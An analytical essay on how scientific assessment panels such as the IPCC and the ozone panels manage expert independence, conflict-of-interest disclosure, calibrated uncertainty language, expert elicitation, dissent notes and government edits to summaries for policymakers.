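The simplest way to make experts independent is to have them serve in a personal capacity, as members of the ozone panels and the UN AI panel do. Each member then speaks for herself, whoever nominated her. Under a related rule, IPCC authors should avoid approving text on a government's behalf if they helped write it. But these rules don't change who pays an expert's salary. Service on the ozone technology panel is voluntary and takes a lot of time, so it suits people whose employers are happy to let them do it, and those employers may have interests of their own.

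Panels also try to balance their membership. The ozone technology panel aims to draw about half its members from developing countries, and publishes a table of the expertise it still needs. The IPCC reserves places for each region on its elected bureau but, according to IISD, has said it sets no regional or gender quotas for authors.

Choosing authors for regional balance can leave a panel with less expertise. In the 2007 assessment, five of the seven regional chapters on impacts had at most one contributing author from outside the region, and some scientists complained that this excluded leading experts who lived elsewhere. Researchers in developing countries complained that their governments did not always nominate the best people, either because officials didn't know who they were or for political reasons. The InterAcademy Council recommended recruiting local experts wherever possible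 and bringing in outsiders when they had something essential to add.

A panel can be balanced by region and still be one-sided in its opinions. Some people who gave evidence to the InterAcademy Council said lead authors left out views they disagreed with. The Council's reviewers took this seriously and warned that authors tend to give their own views too much weight. This is probably the main weakness of expert control, because if the authors have the last word, nobody can make them include what they left out.

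Publishing the review comments helps, since critics can at least see what the authors rejected. Without that record, nobody could have reconstructed the glacier error in such detail. But answering the comments takes time. Drafts of the 2007 assessment drew 90,000 comments, a few thousand for an average chapter, and the InterAcademy Council doubted that authors could consider each one properly. It proposed that review editors pick out the most important issues for a detailed answer, with short answers to other substantive points and none to editorial corrections.

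Keeping funders from influencing the text is harder. The UN's regular budget pays for the radiation committee, while the IPCC depends partly on voluntary contributions, which Velasco and colleagues think may influence its priorities or timing. When the InterAcademy Council reviewed the IPCC, the home country of one co-chair in each working group paid for the group's support staff. Only developed countries had been willing to do this, which limited who could become a co-chair, and the co-chair whose country paid usually had a particularly strong voice. Tucker and colleagues propose that donors pay into a common pool, so that no government's money supports a particular report. Donors might well give less under that arrangement.

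The last device, a ban on policy recommendations, limits what a panel can discuss. The ozone technology panel may make technical recommendations when the parties ask, but it cannot judge the merits of a country's plans. The radiation committee cannot consider a technology's economic effects or benefits. A government deciding whether nuclear power is worth its risks can learn about the risks from the committee, but has to look elsewhere for the benefits and economic effects.

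### Disclosing interests

Disclosure of interests is standard practice, but panels disagree about who should see the declarations. Tucker and colleagues report that the European Medicines Agency, which evaluates drugs for the EU, lets anyone search its experts' individual forms, while the World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps individual forms confidential, and its own committees review them.

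The European Medicines Agency is also strict about which interests its experts may have. Under the rules described in its *Revision of Policy 0044* (2025), they may no longer have a current job, advisory role or financial interest in a medical device company. Where the agency requires a waiting period after an interest ends, it now generally lasts three years.

EFPIA, the federation of European drug companies, warned that some of the changes could make it harder to find suitable experts. Drug companies have an obvious reason to say so, but the agency has had the same worry. In 2013, it held a public workshop called "Best expertise vs conflicts of interests", according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Experts to submit updated declarations of interests by end January 2015*. In a small medical field, many of the people who understand a drug may have worked with its manufacturer.

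The IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy (2024) distinguishes conflicts from bias. An author has a conflict of interest if she could gain directly and materially from what a report concludes. Someone who merely holds a strong opinion has a bias, which the IPCC manages by putting people with different views on the same team. Before authors start work, the bureau of their working group checks their disclosure forms. An author with a conflict must resolve it, for instance by selling shares or staying out of certain discussions. The IPCC can make an exception for someone whose contribution is unique, but must then publish the conflict and its reasons for keeping the author.

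Outsiders do not normally see the IPCC's conflict-of-interest forms, and the secretariat destroys them five years after the assessment cycle ends. The committee that rules on difficult cases consists of the IPCC's elected leaders and two legal experts from its parent organisations. Readers therefore have to trust the IPCC's judgement of its own people. The policy's stated aims are to keep the burden of reporting low and to encourage participation, which matters to an organisation that relies on more than a thousand volunteers.

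The ozone technology panel has found a reasonable compromise. Members declare their interests every year, and the secretariat publishes each declaration. A member may withhold information for reasons such as national security or commercial confidentiality, but must then stay out of all discussions and decisions on the subject. If a dispute can't be settled informally, three-quarters of the panel can vote to exclude a member from an area of work. An excluded member may still answer colleagues' questions, so the panel doesn't lose that member's knowledge completely.

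This seems a better model than confidentiality for a field where companies employ or fund many of the leading experts, because readers there have more reason to ask who might gain. Tucker and colleagues want the UN AI panel to publish individual declarations for a similar reason.

### Will governments ignore experts they do not control?

The obvious objection to expert control is that a government can ignore the report without retracting anything, because it never agreed to the findings. Velasco and colleagues count this as a drawback of the radiation committee, which has to rely on other bodies to act on its work.

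Supporters of expert control can reply that governments that set a panel's questions do not also need to control its answers. The parties to the Montreal Protocol choose the technology panel's members, set extra tasks for the panels and have a legal duty to review their controls in the light of the evidence, so they have plenty of reasons to read the reports without having edited them. The radiation committee has no such treaty behind it, but regulators still use its findings. Governments may also disregard a report that they have approved, as the American response to the 1.5°C report showed.

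The reply is most convincing for a panel that reports to a decision-maker. It is much less convincing for a report like the Global Biodiversity Assessment, which covered questions that the treaty's parties had not asked.

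## The case for publishing disagreement and uncertainty

Supporters of government approval and supporters of expert control disagree about who should have the last word on the text. A third group thinks the bigger mistake is to insist on a single agreed statement, because it hides how widely the experts' judgements differ, whoever controls the wording. They argue that policymakers need to know this range, including how bad the most worried experts think things could get.

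Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) made this case against the IPCC in *The Limits of Consensus*, just after its fourth assessment. They thought consensus had served the panel well at first, when governments still needed convincing that the basic science was sound. Once governments were convinced, further agreement mattered less to them than "a full exploration of uncertainty". Consensus reports draw attention to the expected outcome, so policymakers anchor on the number given for it and overlook the more extreme possibilities.

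The best-known example is the sea-level range in the 2007 summary, which left out rapid changes in the flow of the ice sheets. Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus*, which reprints much of the paper, includes others. The IPCC's projections accounted for the effect of a warmer climate on how much carbon the land and oceans hold, but the models used for this left out the carbon in permafrost and made similar assumptions about soils, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. Estimates of the cost of cutting emissions came mainly from models that left out technical progress brought about by the cuts themselves, which would tend to make the estimates too high. An agreed number can therefore be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic.

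The chapters described these limits, but the caveats were often cryptic, and some were missing from the finished summary. Oppenheimer and his co-authors did not accuse anyone of concealment.

### Why experts hide their disagreements

*Masking Disagreement among Experts* (Beatty, 2006) examines a group of scientists who had to decide on the maximum acceptable dose of radiation, a question that was both technically hard and political. They had to weigh the benefits of consensus against those of reporting accurately how far they disagreed. Beatty describes the result of such a choice as a position the experts "jointly accept". A member can accept a number as the group's answer without believing it is the best one.

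Overcoming Bias' *Masking Expert Disagreement* quotes two of the reasons Beatty considers for experts to hide their disagreements. One is the paternalistic idea that the public is supposedly better off hearing one voice, like children whose parents settle their differences in private. The other is that if experts openly contest each other's knowledge, people may wonder whether any of them knows enough. Experts who can't point to a good track record have more to gain from hiding their differences than those who can.

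Another question in the blog post is whether hiding disagreement is itself a sign that experts have a poor record or know less than they pretend. That inference seems hasty, because a panel's members may have a good record and still work under rules that require a single text.

Scientists on environmental panels seem to have similar motives. In *Discerning Experts*, Oppenheimer, Oreskes and colleagues (2019) examined assessments of acid rain, ozone depletion and sea-level rise, and found that participants felt a need to speak with a single voice. They explain why in Scientific American's *Scientists Have Been Underestimating the Pace of Climate Change*. Many scientists feared that officials would mistake a difference of opinion for ignorance and use it as an excuse to do nothing. Others thought that even officials who wanted to act would find it hard without a clear message. There was also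 a belief that reasonable people agree about facts, so anything they disagree about must be mere opinion.

The same essay gives a simple example of how this narrows a reported range. Most scientists on a panel think the answer to some question lies between 1 and 10, but a few think it could be as high as 100. Everybody accepts 1 to 10 as possible, but not everybody accepts 100, so the panel reports 1 to 10. The direction of the error depends on where the unusual opinions lie. If a few members had instead thought the answer could be as low as 0.01, the same habit would have removed the low end.

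### One range, two camps

A panel can also agree on a range wide enough to satisfy every member, which can be just as misleading. Suppose a town on a mountain river asks four hydrologists how far the worst flood of the next fifty years will rise above the current record.

| Forecaster | Best estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 cm | 20–40 cm |
| B | 35 cm | 25–45 cm |
| C | 160 cm | 140–180 cm |
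| D | 175 cm | 150–200 cm |

If they have to write one sentence, they may settle on "between 20 and 200 cm, with a best estimate of 100 cm", where 100 cm is the average of their four estimates. All four can sign it, since the range includes everything they think possible. But none of them expects 100 cm, or anything else between 45 and 140 cm. If the town builds a wall one metre high, it will be either more than twice as high as needed or too low to stop the flood.

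The forecasters disagree because A and B think the ice wall damming a lake upstream will hold, while C and D think it will give way. If the report had said so, the town could have paid someone to survey the ice or drain the lake. The agreed range gives the town no reason to do either.

### The present compromise: calibrated language

The IPCC tries to report uncertainty while still presenting a single agreed view. Its authors attach calibrated terms to the statements they agree on. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the rules, which authors used again for the sixth assessment.

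One scale expresses the probability of an outcome.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors may also use a few extra terms, such as "extremely likely" for 95–100%. The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a probability of 95% is formally "likely" as well as "very likely". A team that can't agree on the stronger term can therefore use the weaker one without making a false statement. Under the guidance, authors should preferably give the actual probability range, such as 90–95%, when they know enough.

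The other scale expresses confidence that a finding is valid, in five levels from "very low" to "very high". Authors first rate the evidence as "limited", "medium" or "robust", according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. Then they rate agreement as "low", "medium" or "high". The two ratings form a grid with nine boxes, and confidence generally rises with stronger evidence and greater agreement. The guidance does not tie each box to a confidence level, so two teams could put a finding in the same box and still express different confidence in it. Confidence is also not a probability, so "high confidence" does not mean an 80% chance of being right.

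#### How a team chooses a term

A chapter team assessing how climate change will affect droughts in a region should decide early where the chapter will describe a range of views and where it needs a collective one. The team should also agree on a fair way to reach the collective view before arguing about any particular finding.

The guidance warns that groups tend to converge on a view once somebody expresses it, and then become overconfident in it. It suggests that each author write down her own judgement of the uncertainty before discussion starts. The team then compares these judgements and rates the evidence and the agreement.

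The authors' next step depends on how much they know. If they can't tell whether droughts will become more or less frequent, they should report only the ratings, such as "limited evidence, low agreement", and explain what could cause either outcome. If they know the direction of the change but not its size, they assign a confidence level where possible. If they can put numbers on the change, they may be able to use the probability scale, and if they have a full probability distribution, they should publish it, including the tails (the unlikely values at either end). If the evidence is overwhelming, they can state the finding as a fact.

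Finally, they write what the guidance calls a "traceable account" in the chapter, which explains the evidence and their reasons for the term they chose.

This procedure gives critics of consensus some of what they want. Mastrandrea and his co-authors say that unlikely outcomes can matter a great deal when they are severe or irreversible, and they encourage authors to report them. They also ask each team member for a judgement before the group can influence it. But they do not ask the team to publish those judgements, so readers see the group's conclusion but not how much its members disagreed at the start.

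#### What the terms leave out

A confidence level can also hide the disagreement behind it. "Medium confidence" may mean that few people have studied the question, or that many have studied it and reached different answers. A research funder would want to know which, but has to look for the traceable account to find out.

Some critics doubt that the IPCC's probability terms have one clear meaning. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, points out that the IPCC calculates likelihoods with both frequentist methods, which treat probability as how often something would happen in repeated trials, and Bayesian methods, which treat it as a degree of belief. He concludes that an IPCC likelihood measures only how compatible the evidence is with a hypothesis, according to some method of scoring it. If so, "likely" may not mean quite the same thing in two different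 findings. Janzwood (2020), in *Confident, likely, or both*, notes that the IPCC's uncertainty framework has stayed the same since 2010 despite complaints that authors apply it inconsistently and that the differences between its scales are unclear.

The system may also affect which findings get attention. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book about the IPCC, argues that because a "key finding" must normally carry a calibrated term, research that doesn't fit the scales, such as small anthropological studies and Indigenous knowledge, ends up looking less important. Some of this research could matter a lot to a government that wants to know why people do or don't prepare for floods.

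Herrando-Pérez et al. (2019) counted the calibrated terms in the physical science volume of the Fifth Assessment Report. The average confidence level was "medium" and the average probability term was "likely", or "unlikely" for statements phrased negatively. They call this tone remarkably conservative and blame it partly on the IPCC's recommendations, along with the complexity of the science and exposure to political attacks.

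An average can't show that the authors were too cautious, though. "Medium" may be right for a long report on many open questions. The count also misses the IPCC's most certain findings, because authors can state those as facts without a term.

### How readers understand the terms

Calibrated language works only if readers understand the words as the authors meant them. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested this on 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, 60% of them students. Each read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and gave a best estimate of the probability the authors had in mind, along with the lowest and highest values that seemed consistent with it.

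One group saw only the sentences. Another could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. A third saw the IPCC's own numerical ranges beside each term, and a fourth saw narrower ranges.

In the first group, only 6% of the ranges people gave for the four main terms fell entirely within the IPCC's definitions. With the table, 13.5% did. For "very likely", the figures were 3% without the table and 6% with it. This is a strict test, because a reader who thought "likely" could mean anything from 60% to 90% would fail it. But people's best estimates were also frequently outside the defined range, and those errors were always towards 50%. People took "very likely" to mean a lower probability than the IPCC intended, and "very unlikely" to mean a higher one.

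*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) reports a much larger experiment, with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. Almost 11,000 people gave valid answers, according to *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016), a paper written for an IPCC meeting on communication. Participants read eight sentences, either with access to the table of definitions or with the numbers printed beside every term, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". In every sample, readers interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

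FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that 40% of interpretations matched the IPCC's when numbers were printed beside the words, compared with 27% when readers had only the table. For "very likely" and "very unlikely", the share roughly doubled. Printing the numbers also made interpretations more similar across languages, which matters for a report that almost every government receives.

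Still, 60% of the interpretations were wrong even with the answer printed in the sentence. Part of the reason may be that the IPCC's definitions don't match how people normally talk. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) based new definitions on how American respondents used the terms, then tested them on British and Australian respondents. About 40% of the British and Australian answers matched the new definitions, and 26% matched the IPCC's. The IPCC's ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" were much narrower and closer to certainty than most people's.

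Budescu recommended that the IPCC redefine its terms to fit ordinary usage, stop the ranges overlapping, and always print numbers. Authors who know more could then give a narrower range, such as "likely (65–75%)". Removing the overlaps and printing numbers seem easy to accept. Redefining the terms has a drawback, because the same word would have different meanings in old and new reports.

These experiments tested members of the public, whereas a minister has advisers who can look up a definition. Readers underestimate the chance of an outcome that the authors call "very likely", but overestimate the chance of a disaster that they call "very unlikely", so the misreading doesn't always make a report seem weaker than it is. But the experiments do show that authors can spend days choosing the right term and still fail to tell readers how sure they are.

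### Expert elicitation

Expert elicitation preserves more of the spread of opinion. It collects each expert's probabilities separately and combines them by a rule, so the experts do not have to agree on an answer. In 2007, Oppenheimer and his co-authors named it as a method the IPCC could have used for long-term sea-level rise, where the models were inadequate. Mastrandrea and colleagues also tell authors to consider formal elicitation when appropriate.

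A 2019 ice-sheet study by Jonathan Bamber and colleagues is a good example of how it works. The organisers began with questions that each had a single numerical answer, such as how much an ice sheet would add to sea level by 2100 if the world warmed by 5°C. They recruited 22 specialists and held two workshops, one in the United States and one in Britain.

Each expert answered a question with a low, a middle and a high number. She thought the true value was equally likely to fall above or below the middle number, her median. She gave it a 5% chance of falling below the low number and a 5% chance of falling above the high one. If she judges her own knowledge well, the true value should fall between the low and high numbers nine times out of ten.

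The experts also answered test questions whose answers the organisers already knew. The organisers used the results to weight each expert by performance, with a method developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, one of the study's authors. An expert earns a high weight if her ranges contain the truth about as often as they should and are narrow enough to be informative. Someone who gives very narrow ranges that keep missing the truth earns little or no weight, however eminent. The organisers then combined the weighted answers into one probability distribution.

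For 2°C of warming, the combined median estimate was that the ice sheets would add 26 cm to sea level by 2100, with a 5% chance of more than 81 cm. For 5°C, the median was 51 cm, with a 5% chance of more than 178 cm. Other causes of sea-level rise, such as the expansion of water as it warms, brought the total at that upper end to more than two metres.

A port authority that saw only the median estimate for 5°C of warming would plan for 51 cm of sea-level rise from the ice sheets, without knowing that specialists saw a one-in-twenty chance of more than three times as much. One cautious colleague may be able to keep the high number out of a negotiated text. In an elicitation, she can only give a low estimate of her own, and her weighting limits how far it moves the combined result.

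But the combined result can still hide a split between two camps. If the town combined its four hydrologists' forecasts with equal weights, the median would fall between 45 and 140 cm, where nobody expects the flood to be. The organisers also have to publish the individual answers, anonymously if necessary, and ask the experts for their reasons, or the town would again hear nothing about the ice.

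#### Do the numbers look too exact?

One objection is that "178 cm" sounds like a measurement, but it summarizes what 22 people believed. Budescu notes that most people avoid exact figures because they can suggest false precision. The experts may also all be wrong if they learned from the same models or overlooked the same process. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that experts tend to underestimate the uncertainty that comes from not fully understanding how a system works.

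Supporters can reply that experts who give a wide range are hardly claiming precision. A range of 51 to 178 cm shows readers how little the experts know, which a phrase like "substantial sea-level rise" does not. Agreed wording also rests on judgement, and it leaves less of a record of whose judgement it was. Rounding the numbers and printing the individual answers beside them would solve much of the remaining problem.

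The weighting is harder to defend. An expert can do well on questions with known answers because she knows the recent data, and this may be a poor guide to how well she can predict the state of an ice sheet at the end of the century. Nobody will be able to check that directly for decades. Weighting experts by their answers still seems better than weighting them by seniority or by how long they are willing to argue, which is roughly what an unstructured meeting does. A panel that used elicitation should also report the result with equal weights, so that readers can see how much the weighting affects it.

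Michael Oppenheimer, a climate scientist at Princeton, co-wrote *The Limits of Consensus*, *Discerning Experts* and the ice-sheet study, so the three are not independent support for these methods. The shared authorship doesn't make their arguments weaker.

### Dissent notes

A dissent note is a footnote or appendix that records a view different from the agreed text. Adding one changes a panel's habits much less than elicitation does, since most of the report can stay as it is. Several of the bodies described earlier, including the IPCC and the ozone technology panel, already allow dissent notes in some form.

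The main benefit of publishing disagreement may be that the panel can agree on a stronger sentence. In the hypothetical panel of nine experts, two reluctant members could hold the text to "possible" because the panel required unanimity, although the other seven would have accepted "likely". If the two could explain their doubts in a note, they would have less reason to block "likely" and the others would have less reason to give way, so readers would get both the stronger word and the objection to it.

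Dissent notes work only if a majority can pass a sentence over a member's objection. If any member can still block the text, a determined one can refuse the note and hold out for weaker wording.

A useful note includes the claim in dispute, how many members disagree, what they believe instead, and why. It might also include what evidence would change their minds. "Some experts disagreed" gives readers almost no information. For the town, the note could read: "Two of the four forecasters expect a rise of at least 140 cm, because they think the ice dam will fail. A survey of the dam could settle the question." When Tucker and colleagues complain that the UN AI panel smooths over dissent, they are objecting to the lack of this sort of information.

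Panel members who write a dissenting note have to oppose colleagues in public and may have to work with them on the next report. This can discourage them from dissenting, so an empty appendix is weak evidence that everyone agreed. Elicitation avoids most of this problem because everybody gives an answer and nobody has to declare a dissent.

A dissenting note can make a minority look larger than it is. If 38 members of a panel agree and two don't, a note as long as the main text would give a poor picture of expert opinion. Stating the numbers helps, but a journalist may still quote one person from each side.

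More radically, Oppenheimer and his co-authors suggested having small groups write short reports on particular risks, perhaps with competing teams. If two teams reached different conclusions about the ice sheets, the disagreement would be obvious. But governments would then have to decide which team to believe, and they set up panels partly to avoid that decision.

### Does published disagreement help those who want delay?

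The most serious objection is that a government that doesn't want to act can quote the dissenters and say that the science isn't settled. The scientists described in *Discerning Experts* already worried about this. Budescu, Broomell and Por observe that some of the IPCC's critics already use uncertainty as an excuse to dismiss its findings altogether.

Delegates have also used the rules for calibrated language to argue over wording. *Uncertainty* describes how Saudi Arabia's delegate kept raising the subject during the 2021 approval session, urging the deletion of text that the authors could not quantify or at least clarify. The delegate also defended the word "main" against "dominant", arguing that "dominant" was not a calibrated term. The chapter treats these interventions as a way to slow the session down and cast doubt on the findings. Germany's delegate used the same rules to push for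 a stronger statement, asking why the summary called it "virtually certain" that land would continue to warm more than the ocean instead of stating this as a fact. The authors replied that natural variability could be too large in the near term for that.

So rules for expressing uncertainty do help people who want to obstruct. But the Saudi delegate needed no published dissent to object to a text that scientists had already agreed on. If opponents will attack an agreed report anyway, hiding the disagreements protects it less than defenders of the practice think.

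Leaving disagreement out of a report may make it easier to attack. *Consilience, convergence, and consensus*, Hawks's comment on an editorial in *Science*, cites the communication researcher Kathleen Hall Jamieson's point that opponents can discredit an appeal to consensus just by finding some scientists who disagree. If a panel has claimed to speak for everyone, it then looks either ignorant or dishonest. An interview with a dissenting member does much less damage if the panel has already said, for example, that two of its forty members disagree and explained why.

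Supporters also argue that uncertainty is often a reason to act sooner. The town's officials have more reason to act on the lake if they know that two forecasters expect a disaster than if they have read only a best estimate of 100 cm. This persuades officials who want to protect the town, but officials who want to save money will quote A and B.

Whether panels should publish their disagreements depends on what policymakers do with them, which reasoning alone can't settle. Oppenheimer and Oreskes's team recommend more research on how policymakers interpret assessments. They also recommend that panels stop treating consensus as a goal. In their view, authors should report consensus if it emerges from the evidence, and otherwise say where they differ and why.

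The case for publishing disagreement and uncertainty is stronger for some panels than for others. *The Limits of Consensus* said that governments needed to hear about uncertainty more than agreement "with the general credibility of the science of climate change established". A panel in a newer field may not meet that condition. Its readers may first want to know whether the experts agree on anything, and a report made up of individual probabilities and dissents could leave them unsure. Such a panel could still state plainly what its members agree on and then give the spread of opinion on the rest.

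## What governments change when they approve a summary

Outsiders can check some of what happens to a summary during approval, because drafts leak, observers take notes and authors write about it afterwards. Delegates may delete a finding, qualify it, or reframe it to make a different point. They may also add something, or fail to approve any text.

All of these except complete failure happened in Berlin in April 2014, when governments approved the summary of the Fifth Assessment's volume on cutting emissions. The examples below come from *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014) in the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers international environmental talks.

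| Change | Draft | Approved summary |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Graphs of emissions by countries' income group | No graphs |
| Qualification | A well-designed system of tradable emission permits can be cost-effective | It can be "in principle", and its implementation "depends on national circumstances" |
| Reframing | The private sector can play an important role in cutting emissions | In many countries, it plays central roles in causing emissions as well as in cutting them |
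| Addition | Emissions will grow without additional efforts to reduce them | They will grow without additional efforts "beyond those in place today" |

Only the deletion did obvious damage. A careful economist might have written the caveat about permits, and the addition makes its sentence more precise.

### One adjective in 1995

The most famous change to an IPCC summary replaced a single word. In November 1995, governments met in Madrid to approve the summary of the Second Assessment's volume on physical science. The scientists wanted to call the human influence on the climate "appreciable". Saudi Arabia and Kuwait objected that the evidence was too preliminary. After a long search for another adjective, the session agreed that "the balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate."

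An appreciable influence is large enough to matter, while a discernible one only has to be detectable. The delegates therefore weakened the sentence, but they may not have made it an understatement, because the new research behind it was mainly about whether scientists could detect a human pattern in the temperature record.

The louder complaint was that the IPCC was exaggerating. After the Madrid session, the scientist Ben Santer revised the chapter he had led, partly to make it consistent with the discussion there. The physicist Frederick Seitz accused the IPCC in the *Wall Street Journal* of removing scientists' doubts, and the IPCC answered that the revision followed its rules.

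### Emissions by income group

The deletions in Berlin were much larger. The draft summary sorted countries into the World Bank's four income groups and showed how each group's emissions had changed. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, compared a leaked draft with the approved text and found that some graphs were missing. One showed that emissions from upper-middle-income countries, which include China, rose steeply between 2000 and 2010 and almost caught up with those of high-income countries. Another showed that median emissions per person were still about nine times higher in high-income countries than in low-income ones.

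Saudi Arabia led the objections, with support from India, Egypt, Venezuela and others. Opponents said that a country's income at one moment gave a biased picture and did not "capture history", meaning the past emissions of countries that industrialised early. They also said openly that the issue was political, because negotiators would use the summary in the talks that led to the Paris Agreement. The climate treaty divided countries into only two main groups, and the richer developing countries had reason to fear that finer categories would bring them new obligations.

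The authors replied that income explained emissions better than any other indicator they had assessed. They said that using the treaty's groups instead would hide the poorest countries, whose emissions were still low. A co-chair of the working group warned that omitting the analysis would reduce the IPCC's scientific credibility. On the last day of a three-day side meeting, the authors offered to keep roughly the same groups and remove the word "income" everywhere except in a footnote, but several countries still refused.

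Delegates then deleted three figures and part of a fourth, along with two paragraphs and part of another. The deleted analysis stayed in the chapters of the full report, but China, India, Saudi Arabia and others opposed telling readers where to find it, and the session removed two references that were already in the summary.

Mexico, Madagascar and Saint Lucia joined the United States and the European Union in expressing concern about the decision, so the dispute was not simply between rich and poor countries. The countries that had objected to the text also lost something, because it mentioned emissions counted by where people consume goods, a method that tends to favour exporters such as China. But deletion was the one outcome that no government had to defend at home. John Broome, the author who had seen colleagues threaten to resign, wrote in *At the IPCC* (London Review of Books) that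 some sections suffered because the delegations' views could not be reconciled.

Some governments tried to distance themselves from the chapters too. *Developing countries express reservations over IPCC Report* (Raman, 2014) lists twelve developing countries that put reservations or conditions on record, but these statements did not change the chapters.

### Stavins's complaint and the replies

Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist, shared responsibility for the Berlin summary's section on international cooperation. He published his letter of complaint to the co-chairs as *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (2014). The plenary reached his section at about 10 p.m. on the final Friday and quickly sent it to a side meeting, which had two hours to find acceptable wording. The delegates deleted almost 75% of the text, including nearly all the explanations and examples, and the plenary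 approved the rest at about 3 a.m.

Government approval can leave a statement with little content. The approved summary states that the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on emissions, "offers lessons" on participation, implementation and environmental effectiveness, but doesn't state what they are.

Nearly all the delegates behaved in the same way, so Stavins did not blame particular countries. Many were negotiators under the climate treaty, and the IPCC was asking them to approve a critical assessment of research on their own negotiations. He called this an "irreconcilable conflict of interest". One or two countries could get an example removed, because a single objection could stop the process. He wanted the IPCC to stop seeking unanimous approval for text on this subject, and to direct the public to the chapters and the longer technical summary, which governments do not edit.

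The co-chairs replied in the IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2 (International Cooperation)* (2014). They agreed that text had been removed because governments were unlikely to approve it, but said that the authors had accepted the final version and that the chapters were unchanged. They therefore considered the summary scientifically credible, "even if scientists would like to see a much broader consensus".

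The authors' consent is weak evidence, though, because Stavins felt he had no choice. He later said that refusing would have "brought down the house of cards" and that he "eventually gave in", according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund.

Other authors disagreed about the remedy. David Victor, who also worked on the Berlin report, told National Geographic (2014) that intergovernmental bodies that need consensus are "very bad at handling politically difficult topics". He saw no way to fix this and thought the public should look more to national assessments. Ottmar Edenhofer, one of the co-chairs, thought the main problem was the entanglement of facts and values, not the procedure, according to PIK's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments*. Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha (2014), in *Political Implications of Data Presentation*, defended approval. They argued that shielding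 the summary from governments would make it less relevant to policy, and that governments' ownership of it distinguishes the IPCC's work from many other technical reports. They wanted scientists and governments to talk more and to start sooner.

Stavins is closer to these critics than his letter suggests. In *Understanding the IPCC*, a follow-up he wrote for Resources after some commentators portrayed him as an opponent of the IPCC, he stressed that governments had only deleted text from his section, not added any. He also thought it "hardly trivial" that every government had formally agreed that humans were changing the climate. He and the critics disagree about whether the governments' agreement justified leaving the section nearly empty, but none of them claims that governments made it false.

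### Copenhagen, six months later

In *The Final Stage of IPCC AR5* (2014), Stavins describes how he put everything that delegates had cut from his section in Berlin back into the draft of the Fifth Assessment's longer synthesis report. He then met individually with nearly a dozen important delegations. When they raised concerns, he mostly added accurate text from the chapters instead of deleting anything, and he gave up only one sentence.

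This supports the idea that earlier conversations help, but the longer report did not need line-by-line approval. The authors did not try to put the Berlin material back into the short summary, because they saw no point. Stavins called this "self-censorship".

In *Intergovernmental Expert Consensus in the Making* (2021), Kari De Pryck used ethnographic methods to study how that short summary was produced. She found that authors and governments had reached consensus on the document as a whole rather than on each statement. The text had accumulated compromises from different stages, and both authors and governments wanted to see their own perspectives in it. A delegation could therefore accept a sentence it disliked if the summary also contained one it needed. She also found that mixing scientific and diplomatic language tended to present climate change as a problem without politics or context.

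If she is right, whether governments keep, change or cut a sentence depends partly on what else is in the summary, so it is risky to read any single approved sentence as what they jointly believe.

### A line that Finland wanted

Governments approved the Sixth Assessment's synthesis report in March 2023. Its draft summary took much of its wording from earlier reports in the same assessment, often verbatim. Delegates still had to decide which messages mattered most, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023).

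Finland tried to have the summary name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change. Saudi Arabia objected and the statement was left out, according to a journalist's account in EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*. The approved summary instead says that human activities, "principally through emissions of greenhouse gases", have unequivocally caused global warming. The underlying reports still show how much fossil fuels contribute.

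If Finland proposed the line during the session, as the account suggests, then one government stopped another from strengthening the summary. EcoWatch instead presents this as governments weakening it. Saudi Arabia failed to remove "unequivocally" in 2021, which suggests that a government can keep a sentence out much more easily than it can remove wording that the authors insist on.

### Comparing the drafts systematically

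*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compared drafts with the approved versions of all eight summaries from the Fourth and Fifth Assessments. Each approved version was longer than its draft, by between 17% and 53%. Even the Berlin summary was 27% longer than the draft that governments had reviewed, although so much had been cut from it.

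Some of the most sensitive passages grew the most.

| Passage in the Fifth Assessment | Words in the review draft | Words in the approved summary |
|---|---|---|
| Observed temperature increase | 132 | 217 |
| The apparent slowdown in warming, or "hiatus" | 54 | 128 |
| Cumulative emissions | 145 | 275 |
| Global economic impacts | 113 | 259 |
| International cooperation | 677 | 233 |

The count for international cooperation shows a cut of 66%, which broadly confirms Stavins's account, although it is measured from an earlier draft than he used.

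Mach and colleagues also classified all 886 revisions to the summary on climate impacts, which governments approved in March 2014. The summary's writers made about two-thirds of them before the approval session, in response to written comments, mostly to make the text clearer and more rigorous. Revisions during the session more often added examples or made findings more relevant to policy. Only about 6% of the purposes the researchers assigned to these later revisions concerned how heavily a statement was qualified.

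This is the best evidence that governments usually do something other than weaken a summary, but it has two limits. Chris Field, one of the researchers, had co-chaired the group that wrote the impacts summary, and the team relied on its own knowledge of the session to judge the reason for each change. Word counts also can't show whether a passage became weaker, because a finding can double in length when delegates add caveats. Field compared some approved statements to "Christmas trees with 57 different qualifying statements", though he still considers the approved summary entirely consistent with the science.

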